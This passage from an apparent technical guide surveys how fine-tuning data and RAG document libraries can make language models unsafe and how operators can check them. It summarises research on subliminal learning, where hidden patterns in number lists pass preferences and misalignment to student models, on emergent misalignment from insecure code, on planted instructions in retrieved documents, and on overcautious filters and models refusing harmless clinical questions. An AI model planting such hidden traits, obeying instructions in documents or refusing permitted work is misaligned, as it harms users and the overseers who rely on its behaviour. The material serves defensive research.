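Filtering out pairs because the request is harmful can delete many good refusals. Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful requests with good refusals and 20 with harmful answers. A check that flags 90% of pairs containing a harmful request would delete 450 refusals to remove 18 harmful answers. A check of the response in context, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would also remove 18 harmful answers but only about five refusals. Ayala's data probably had a similar structure, with violent text in the request and a harmless label as the response.

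### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Losing the refusals matters because harmless fine-tuning data can undo much of a model's safety training, as the school mathematics problems did in Maini and colleagues' experiment. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used instruction datasets. They then used Llama Guard 3 to measure how often the model complied with harmful requests.

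| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 random examples | 18.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 examples ranked most damaging | 39.0% | 85.0% |

The researchers ranked the examples by comparing the model's internal activity on each one with its activity on two reference sets. Both sets contained the same harmful requests, but one paired them with refusals and the other with harmful answers. The most damaging examples were those that produced activity closer to that of the harmful answers than to that of the refusals. Ranking Alpaca took half an hour and 18.4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

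Removing such examples from larger training sets had a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 complied with 10.25% of harmful requests after training on the filtered code data, compared with 14.5% when the researchers removed examples at random. For mathematics data, the rate was 14.5% with either method.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B's internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but it had shifted towards complying with both. The paper also reports that Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API fail to detect the examples responsible, which is unsurprising because a helpful answer to a harmless question breaks no rule. Training on a thousand such answers with no refusals can still teach the model to answer whatever it is asked.

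A policy against these examples would be hard to write, because researchers disagree about what the examples have in common. Zhang and colleagues point to open-ended questions with long answers. Reddy and colleagues cite earlier work that found mostly lists and mathematics questions, and Reddy's own method removed many arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code.

### Subliminal learning

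A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student, which started from the same base model but never received the system prompt, often named that animal as its favourite. Code and written reasoning also transmitted traits, and the traits transmitted included misalignment.

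van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment. They used open models because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4 models in the original. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, which the researchers filtered and cut to 10,000. They also tried other preferences. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5 7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians. A control student, trained on lists from a model without the special prompt, did so in about 0.06%.

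The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, as happened with elephants, dogs and tigers.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It ranked a random biased list above a random ordinary one only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A guardrail classifier isn't designed for this task, so it would be even less likely to tell them apart.

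A pattern too faint to detect in one list may still show up across a whole file. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion. A developer who has ordinary output from the same model could therefore compare the two for unusual frequencies, but van der Weijden and colleagues saw no such difference in Qwen's numbers.

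Better content checks may help when the data is ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answered everyday requests. A language model that had been told the preference removed any answer showing signs of it, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Later work found that people and language models could often identify the preference from those answers.

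#### Do the teacher and student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues concluded that two models must start from the same parameters for a preference to pass from one to the other, at least through number lists. They argue mathematically that training one such model (the student) to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move the student's parameters toward the other's. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two models had in common. The table gives the share of students that showed a stronger preference than every control student and, among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

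| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. One student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting parameters and data order, though such students were exceptions. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for three animals. The risk is greatest when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another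 version with the same base.

#### A dispute about the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. In their tests, the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

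Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the learning rate tuned separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning did transmit the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed the effect under full fine-tuning, so it isn't peculiar to LoRA. Large add-ons transmitted the preference more strongly when Feng and colleagues penalised big changes to the parameters. Constraining how much the model changed, which might seem a sensible precaution, therefore made the problem worse in these experiments.

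Nief and colleagues also found that a trait learned in fine-tuning can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student model on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A developer who tested it only under the default prompt would have found nothing wrong.

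### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave some malicious or deceptive answers to questions outside programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. This did not happen with models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose.

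A general safety classifier would probably have missed this data, but a different check of each item could have caught it. In one example from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user asks for a web form where people can enter a short biography and a location. The request is innocent, and the answer contains no hate, violence or sexual content. A security scanner or a judge with a policy on safe code would have a good chance of finding the flaw in the code. A scanner would also flag the educational examples, though, so the developer would still need to check the request to learn whether the user wanted insecure code.

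Other datasets have had the same effect, including bad medical advice and mathematics with deliberate mistakes. A medical reviewer could catch the bad advice, and software could catch many of the wrong answers, but a developer who equates safety with avoiding offensive or dangerous content might leave out these accuracy checks. Checks of individual items may also miss harmful examples that people have planted in a dataset.

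One explanation, from Soligo and colleagues (2026), is that a model can fit the bad examples more easily by becoming generally misaligned than by learning to misbehave on only one subject.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the usual misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the test questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates can also misbehave in quite different ways.

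After further training to repair it, a misaligned model can do well on a standard test and still misbehave on other prompts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 35 training steps on correct health advice cut the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0.5%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar repair using 10,000 examples of good behaviour. That model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it still misbehaved on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the coding data. Retesting a trained model is therefore more useful if some of the tests resemble its training data.

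### Estimating what an example does to the model

If checking the text doesn't reveal the damaging examples, a developer can estimate how each example would change the model. One way is to use persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait.

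To screen a training example, the developer compares its response with the one the model would have written itself:

score = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)].

Here *v* is the persona vector, *x* is the request, *y* is the training response, *y*′ is the model's own response, and *a* is the model's internal activity on the request and response. A high score for malice means the training response is more malicious than the model's own, so training on it will probably make the model more malicious. Leaving out the second term makes the check faster, because the model no longer has to respond to every request, but the score can then be high for responses that would hardly change the model.

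*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions with influence functions, which use the model's gradients to estimate how a training example affects the model's later behaviour. A gradient is the direction in which training on an example would move the model's parameters. The last column shows the paper's timings scaled up to the size of Tulu 3.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for 939,343 examples |
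|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, training response only | 57 seconds | 15 hours |
| Persona vector, compared with the model's response | 142 seconds | 37 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 12.6 days |

The time for influence functions leaves out an expensive preparatory calculation.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, each with equal numbers of good and bad examples. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally made the resulting model less malicious. Persona vectors worked well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, whose content is fairly close to malice. They were less reliable on mathematics mistakes, where the faster version sometimes failed completely.

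They also fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations. Training on all the data raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the faster method ranked safest produced a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. This is promising, but 2% to 3% of OpenAssistant is toxic, so an ordinary content filter might have achieved some of this improvement. Malice also rose with the amount of training data, so part of the benefit may have come from training on less data.

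#### A direct comparison with a content check

Reddy and colleagues provide better evidence that these methods find what content checks miss, although they used gradients instead of persona vectors. They compared the gradient of each Tulu 3 example with those of 43,469 unsafe prompt-and-response pairs and removed the 20% that matched most closely. For comparison, they had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rate every example for safety and removed the 20% it rated least safe. The table shows how often the trained models complied with harmful requests altered to get past their safety training.

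| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| 20% removed by the language model's ratings | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| 20% removed by gradients | 37% | 30% | 41% |

The content check made almost no difference, probably because Tulu 3 contains little that breaks a safety policy. Gradient filtering helped all three models without much loss of ability, but they still complied with 30% to 41% of the altered requests. It also discarded almost 188,000 examples, most of which presumably looked fine. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. The researchers limited the computation by using a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and calculating gradients for just its last four blocks of layers.

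The same method was less consistent at finding insecure code. It ranked an insecure example above a secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% in a Qwen model. Both models had already become misaligned through training on insecure code, so these figures don't show how well the method would work as a filter before training.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that using influence estimates changed misalignment rates more reliably than using a written rubric, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. However, Reddy and colleagues' scores from one small Qwen model helped Llama and Olmo, so reusing scores across models can work, but a developer should test that first.

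#### Choosing what to look for

Influence estimates can detect patterns that no reader would notice. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used lists of numbers generated at random, without a teacher model. Long and Paulo estimated how much each number would push a model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal, then skipped some of the numbers during training. This selection alone changed the model's answer. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best varied between models, but it suggests that a filter can affect a model through what it leaves out, even when every item is meaningless. The researchers chose the numbers for that purpose, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary safety filter would create a preference by accident.

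They also had to know which preference to look for. Using persona vectors likewise requires knowing which trait to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used vectors for eight traits to compare two sets of documents that taught a model false facts. Only the vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) separated the two sets on all seven facts tested. According to the paper, the method can't flag a dataset whose harmful effect nobody anticipated.

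*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses a method that does not require choosing a trait in advance. The researchers fine-tune the model first, then look for internal features that have become more active on the training data. A developer can inspect those features for problems, but only after training the model on data that may turn out to be unusable.

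## How are the checks applied to documents in a RAG system?

Documents in a RAG library affect the model's answers only while they are in the library, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. An operator can check a document when it enters the library, when the system retrieves part of it, and when the model writes an answer.

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists write a 12-page protocol for treating overdoses and add it to the library behind the hospital's chatbot. Software splits the protocol into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A nurse then asks the chatbot how to treat a patient who has swallowed too many tablets. The system looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's numbers, and often also for passages that share exact words with the question. The language model uses the best matches to write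 an answer.

### Cost and coverage at each point

The table assumes a library of one million passages, 50,000 questions a day and five passages retrieved per question. A service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, retrieves at most five by default, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases*.

| Checking point | Texts to check | What the classifier can use | What it misses |
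|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1 million, once | The passage and the document around it | Who will ask about it, and why |
| Retrieval | 250,000 a day | The passage, the question and the user's role | What the model will do with the passage |
| Answer | 50,000 a day | The question, the passages and the answer | Useful passages that never reached the model |

Checking documents at entry requires the fewest checks in the long run, because the number of checks at retrieval would exceed one million after four days. No user is waiting, so the operator can also use a slower, more accurate classifier. But the classifier has to judge each passage without the user's question. A table of toxic doses helps a nurse, but the hospital would not want its public chatbot to show it to a patient in crisis.

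A retrieval check can take the question and the user into account. In NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, "retrieval rails" can reject a passage before the model receives it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to check retrieved text without generating an answer, a method that would also suit a scan of the whole library.

A retrieval check makes the user wait, so its place in the sequence matters. *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 Anthropic engineering post, describes a design in which the search returns 150 passages and a second model keeps the 20 most relevant. Checking passages after that step takes 20 checks per question instead of 150. Even then, 18% of questions would lose at least one good passage if the false positive rate were 1% and errors were independent. An operator can save time by looking up the verdict stored when the document was added and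 running new checks only for risks that depend on the question or the user.

The answer check is the only one that can catch harmful content the model adds from its own knowledge, but it runs after the model has written the answer. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the operator pays for both the check and the generation when an answer is blocked, but only for the check when a question is blocked.

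Some designs don't check retrieved passages before the model uses them to write an answer. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes one that checks the user's prompt before retrieval and the answer before delivery, but retrieves passages and writes the answer in a single step. Protection against a bad passage then depends on what the operator did when adding documents to the system and on the final check.

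### How splitting removes context

Splitting a long document into passages lets the system find the one relevant paragraph, so the model doesn't have to process the rest. Passages are usually no more than a few hundred tokens long. In its post, Anthropic advises skipping retrieval for libraries under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, because the operator can put the whole library in the prompt.

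When a document is split into passages, one passage often depends on text in another. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a sentence from an article about Berlin that begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants". On its own, the sentence could be about any large city. Anthropic gives the example of a passage that reports a company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter but doesn't name the company or the quarter.

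Missing context can cause a guardrail classifier to flag a harmless passage or clear one it should flag. If a leaflet has the heading "Never do any of the following" and the list falls into the next passage, the list alone looks like a set of instructions. A discharge letter might give a patient's name in one passage and say "she tested positive for hepatitis" in another. A check for personal data could clear the second passage because it contains no name, but a system that retrieved both passages would reveal whose diagnosis it was.

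One remedy is to check the whole document as well as its passages. Another is to restore the missing context to each passage. Anthropic had a small Claude model read each document and write 50 to 100 tokens explaining where each passage came from. The software then added this explanation to the front of the passage. With 800-token passages, this cost $1.02 per million tokens of documents, or about $816 for a library of one million passages. When the added text was used in both search by meaning and search by exact words, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 2.9%.

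Anthropic measured only the effect on search, but a line such as "from the emergency department's overdose protocol" should help a classifier too. Other methods add the context to a passage's embedding and leave its text unchanged. *ConTra* (2026) points out that a model that ranks the results then receives only the original text. A guardrail classifier wouldn't see the added context either.

### Four questions about a passage

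A check can test whether a passage is harmful, whether it contains personal data, whether it contains instructions aimed at the model, and whether it is relevant to the user's question. An operator should store the four results separately because each requires a different response.

The harm check compares the passage with the policy, much as a pretraining data filter does with a web page. The operator can remove a passage that fails or restrict who may retrieve it.

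A patient's address breaks no rule against violence or hate, so personal data needs a different approach. AWS warns that if an operator doesn't remove sensitive data before documents enter the library, the system may reveal it to people who shouldn't have it. AWS describes two designs. The first redacts the data before storage, so nobody can retrieve it. The second keeps the data and limits access by the user's role. This suits a hospital, where doctors need to know which patient a letter is about, but it fails if someone assigns a user the wrong role.

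Most instructions in documents, such as "send this form to the pharmacy", are meant for people. A check has to distinguish these from instructions aimed at the model, which a general safety classifier may miss because they need not be hateful or violent. People sometimes plant documents in a library to mislead the model, so operators should also control who can add documents.

Relevance is the only one of the four that always requires the question. A passage about parking charges is irrelevant to the nurse's question but could answer a visitor's, so a low relevance score justifies leaving the passage out of one answer, but not removing it from the library.

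### When to redo the stored verdicts

A stored verdict applies only to the versions of the passage, classifier and policy used to produce it. The operator can apply a new threshold to saved scores, but must score every passage again if the policy or classifier changes. In tests by Kang and colleagues, even upgrading from one Llama Guard model to a newer one changed recall sharply.

The new scan has to include the passages that the old check removed, because the new policy may allow them, so the operator must have kept them. At the illustrative prices used earlier for pretraining data, rescoring a million passages would cost between $10 and $1,000, depending on the classifier. Until the scan finishes, the operator can save the new verdicts separately and keep using the old ones, so that the verdicts in use never mix two policies. Splitting the documents differently also requires a full rescan,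 because the new passages have no verdicts.

### Groundedness: do the passages support the answer?

Checking the passages doesn't show whether the model used them correctly, so the answer can also be checked for groundedness, which is whether the retrieved documents support it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* distinguishes this from relevance, which here means whether the answer addresses the question. In its example, the documents give London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, and "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

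An answer can also be ungrounded even when every figure in it comes from the source. In another of AWS's examples, a bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late. A chatbot would misinform the customer if it said this was the card's transaction charge.

Groundedness measures how well an answer agrees with the documents, so it can't show that the documents are true or safe. An answer that repeats a dangerous passage is fully grounded. Microsoft offers a tool that corrects ungrounded text, for example by changing "SuperWidget v2.1" to "SuperWidget v2.2" to match the source. If the source were out of date and the model had been right, the tool would introduce an error.

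AWS gives each answer a grounding score and a relevance score, and blocks it if either is below a threshold. Operators choose between two versions of the check. Classic lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, while Standard allows for reasoning and conversation. AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversational use of Standard and advises operators to retest their thresholds if they switch versions. They can switch by accident, because updating the settings without naming the version restores Classic.

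A riskier default affects operators who use the groundedness check, which requires them to label the retrieved passages as the source. Text with that label skips every other check, including those for harmful content and personal data, unless the operator adds a second label. An operator could therefore exempt the passages from the safety checks without noticing.

#### Scoring stored answers in bulk

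To score past answers, the operator needs a file in which each row contains a question, the retrieved passages and the answer. The remaining steps follow the general procedure for batches. NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics* describes a tool that uses a language model as judge and can either score stored answers or generate new ones and score those. These are four of its measures.

| Measure | What it tests | What each row must contain |
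|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Whether the passages relate to the question | Question, passages |
| Context recall | Whether the passages cover everything in a reference answer | Question, passages, reference answer |
| Response groundedness | Whether the passages support the answer | Passages, answer |
| Response relevancy | Whether the answer addresses the question | Question, passages, answer |

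Together, the measures help locate a fault. If context relevance is low, the search is finding the wrong passages. If context relevance is high but groundedness is low, the model is adding claims that the passages don't support.

For groundedness, the judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2, and the tool converts the rating to 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 0.95 could mean that one answer in 20 has no support or that one in ten has only partial support, so the operator should look at how many answers received each rating.

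Blocking poorly supported answers also has a drawback, since it can withhold correct ones. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* describes a test in which a language model judged answers to patients' questions, and software replaced any it called incorrect with advice to contact the clinic. The error rate fell from 31.9% to 10.8% for Mistral Large, but only from 6.5% to 5.2% for OpenAI's o3. For o3 and GPT-4.1, the filter removed just one harmful error each. These error rates do not count needless referrals as errors. The researchers concluded that the filter was impractical as a safety measure.

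### Safe documents and a safe model can still give unsafe answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests stay safe when they answer from harmless documents. It compared 11 models' answers to 5,592 harmful questions with and without five passages retrieved from English Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

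| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained an unsafe document. With retrieval, 9.2% of Llama 3 8B's answers were unsafe, and 82% of those unsafe answers came from sets with only safe documents. A perfect document filter would therefore have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%.

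In some of these answers, An and colleagues found that the model had used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. In others, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. They suspect that the model fails to refuse because the request to summarise sources differs so much from the examples used in safety training.

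Gemma 7B's low rate is misleading because the model was bad at using documents in general. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages it received.

Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge, because a long answer about a sensitive subject gives a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm than a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise as safe. The count of unsafe documents is also uncertain. Llama Guard was less accurate on documents than on the chatbot responses it was trained to judge, so the researchers counted a document as unsafe only if Llama 3 70B also classified it as unsafe. This reduces false alarms but misses more harmful documents.

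#### A test that controls what the model reads

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the effects more carefully in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated documents. Three classifiers judged each response by majority vote.

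Every model gave unsafe responses most often when one of the documents contained the answer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% when a document contained the answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 15.9% and 82.9%. The classifiers did not flag every correct answer as unsafe. The researchers thought the classifiers probably should have flagged some of the answers they passed, typically descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes.

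Documents that were merely on the same topic had a smaller effect than Bloomberg's results suggest. With them, three of the five models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen clearly so. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied it from its own knowledge. All five models were safest with unrelated documents, so longer input alone doesn't explain the drop in safety.

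The harmful answers in this test all came from ordinary Wikipedia articles. A filter strict enough to remove those articles would also remove a good deal of history and chemistry. Both studies used small or old models, and the difference between Qwen and the others shows that results for one model don't apply to another. An operator has to test the chosen model with its document library connected, using an answer check that suits the subject. Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of responses overall, but on questions about fraud ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and WildGuard 16.2%.

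### Retrieved passages can change a classifier's verdict

The answer check can also be unreliable, because adding passages to a classifier's input can change its verdict on the same question or answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia documents. Three of the classifiers were versions of Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrail classifiers.

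The documents made none of the questions less harmful, but on average 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about nine-tenths of those changes were from right to wrong, so its recall fell by roughly 19 percentage points.

The researchers also tested verdicts on eight language models' answers to these questions. Adding the documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts. They read 150 of the changed verdicts and judged that 64% had changed for the worse.

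On harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were mistakes. The documents made the classifiers more likely to return "safe" in both tests, which lowered recall but also prevented some false positives. Raising the threshold has much the same effect, but this shift was unintended. One document was enough to cause most of the changes.

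Neither remedy worked well. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced the number of changes in many cases, but for four of the five classifiers, it made the remaining changes to verdicts on questions more likely to be mistakes.

Including retrieved passages in the classifier's input can also skew offline scores. If a company connects its chatbot to a library and starts sending the retrieved passages to the classifier with each answer, the flagged rate could fall even if the answers were no safer. A simple precaution is to leave the passages out when checking an answer for harm and include them only when checking groundedness. Some answers, such as "Yes, follow the steps in the second document", make no sense without the passages. To check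 those for harm, the operator needs the classifier's error rates measured with passages in the input.

### How a hospital could lose its overdose guidance

Suppose the hospital's library has 20,000 passages, all acceptable, including 200 about treating overdoses. The hospital filters passages at entry with a general safety classifier that flags 60% of the overdose passages, because they mention self-harm and lethal doses, and 1% of the others. The filter removes 120 overdose passages and 198 others. The report to the hospital's managers shows that it removed 1.6% of the library, which looks harmless.

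Suppose a complete answer to the nurse's question requires three passages: one on the antidote, one on when to take a blood sample, and one on patients who need different treatment. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, it keeps all three only 6% of the time. It keeps one or two of them 72% of the time and none 22% of the time.

Losing only some of the passages may be the most dangerous outcome. If the passage on exceptions is missing, the model can write a clear, relevant and fully grounded answer that is wrong for the patient. Neither a harm check nor a groundedness check would flag it.

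Losing all three is not necessarily safer, because the model may answer from memory. An and colleagues gave models five unrelated passages with each harmless question and told them to use only those. Phi-3 Medium still answered 29% of the questions correctly from its own knowledge, while Llama 3 8B did so for 0.3%. A model that behaves like Phi-3 Medium might give the nurse treatment advice that the hospital has since replaced.

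Hospitals have run into milder versions of this problem. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default content filter on a London hospital group's GPT-4 service blocked prompts whose language it classified as violent, so the team had to install a custom configuration. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, a content filter stopped GPT-4 from giving a usable response to 3 of 200 emergency department notes, and the researchers excluded those notes. That is only 1.5%, but notes that mention violence or self-harm probably come from the patients it is most dangerous for a hospital to overlook.

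A more lenient classifier may miss harmful questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false positives on medical questions but blocked only 46% of the harmful ones. A hospital would do better to write a policy that allows clinical guidance and choose a classifier that can apply it.

The hospital can also find the mistakes before they affect anyone. If it calculated the removal rate by subject, it would find 60% for overdoses and 1% for everything else. At a minute each, a pharmacist could read all 318 removed passages in a little over five hours, restore the ones removed by mistake and mark them as approved so that the next scan doesn't remove them again. The hospital can keep passages that suit staff but not patients and let only staff retrieve them.

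Measuring context recall would show the gap directly. The pharmacists use the full protocol to write reference answers to a few dozen important questions, and the hospital measures context recall before and after each filtering job. If a reference answer contains three facts and the passages left after filtering cover only one, context recall falls to about a third, even though groundedness may stay at 100%.

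Restoring the passages may not be enough if the model's supplier also filters requests. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that send requests about biology or chemistry to another model. The paper also reports that researchers have rarely measured how often medical systems decline questions that are safe to answer.

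### Removal from a library and removal from training data

The hospital can reverse its mistake in a day because filtering documents doesn't change the model. If the operator moves flagged passages to a separate store instead of deleting them, it can restore one by putting it back in the search index, and the next answer can use it. A developer who removes the same protocol from pretraining data has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch to undo the mistake. An operator can therefore accept more false positives in a document library than a developer can in a training set, provided somebody reads what the filter removed.

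Removing documents from the library also achieves less than filtering training data, because a model that learned about a dangerous subject in training can still discuss it even if the library contains no passages about it. A model trained on filtered data can still use knowledge it finds in its prompt, so a developer who filtered the training data needs to apply a matching policy to the library.

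Text that someone may later have to withdraw is better kept in the RAG library than used for fine-tuning. If a clerk adds a patient's letter to the library by mistake, the hospital can delete it the same afternoon, along with its search index entry and any saved answers that quote it. If the hospital had fine-tuned a model on the letter, deleting the file would not remove what the model had learned from it.

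## What goes wrong when one classifier both filters the data and grades the result?

When a developer uses the same guardrail classifier to filter a collection of text and then to check what remains, the check reveals almost nothing about what the filter missed. Developers may be tempted to reuse the classifier because they have already chosen and tested it.

Suppose a collection of one million documents includes 10,000 harmful ones, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It removes 9,000 harmful documents and 9,900 harmless ones, leaving 981,100 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the developer runs the classifier again at the same threshold, it flags none of them, because it has already passed every one. The correction formula can't recover the true harmful rate from this 0% flagged rate, because the classifier's recall and false positive rate on the filtered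 collection are both zero.

A second classifier with 80% recall, whose errors are unrelated to the first one's, would find about 800 of the 1,000. At a 1% false positive rate, it would also flag about 9,800 harmless documents, so people would read about 13 flagged documents for each harmful one.

The two classifiers' errors are often related, though. If both learned from the same labelled examples, they may both miss the same coded insults. Suppose the second classifier catches 7,800 of the 9,000 documents that the first one caught, but only 200 of the 1,000 that it missed. Its overall recall is still 80%, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal that it catches only 20% of the documents the first one missed.

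| Second check | Harmful documents found | Developer's estimate of how many remained |
|---|---|---|
| Same classifier | 0 | 0 |
| Different classifier, unrelated errors | 800 | 1,000 |
| Different classifier, shared blind spots | 200 | 250 |

The estimates in the last two rows divide the number found by 80%. In all three cases, the true number is 1,000.

Comparing the two classifiers on the unfiltered collection doesn't solve this. If their errors were unrelated, the total number of harmful documents would be about the number the first catches times the number the second catches, divided by the number both catch. Here that gives 9,000 × 8,000 / 7,800, or 9,231, which suggests the filter missed about 230 documents. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), estimates based on agreement fail when models share errors.

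### How common are shared blind spots?

Guardrail classifiers with different names can be built on the same model or trained on the same data. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), both versions of Aegis-Guard are Llama Guard models with further training. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes two popular datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, that developers use both to train guardrails and to test them. Language models supplied some of the labels. A guardrail that learned a labelling mistake from one of these datasets could be marked correct for repeating it in the test.

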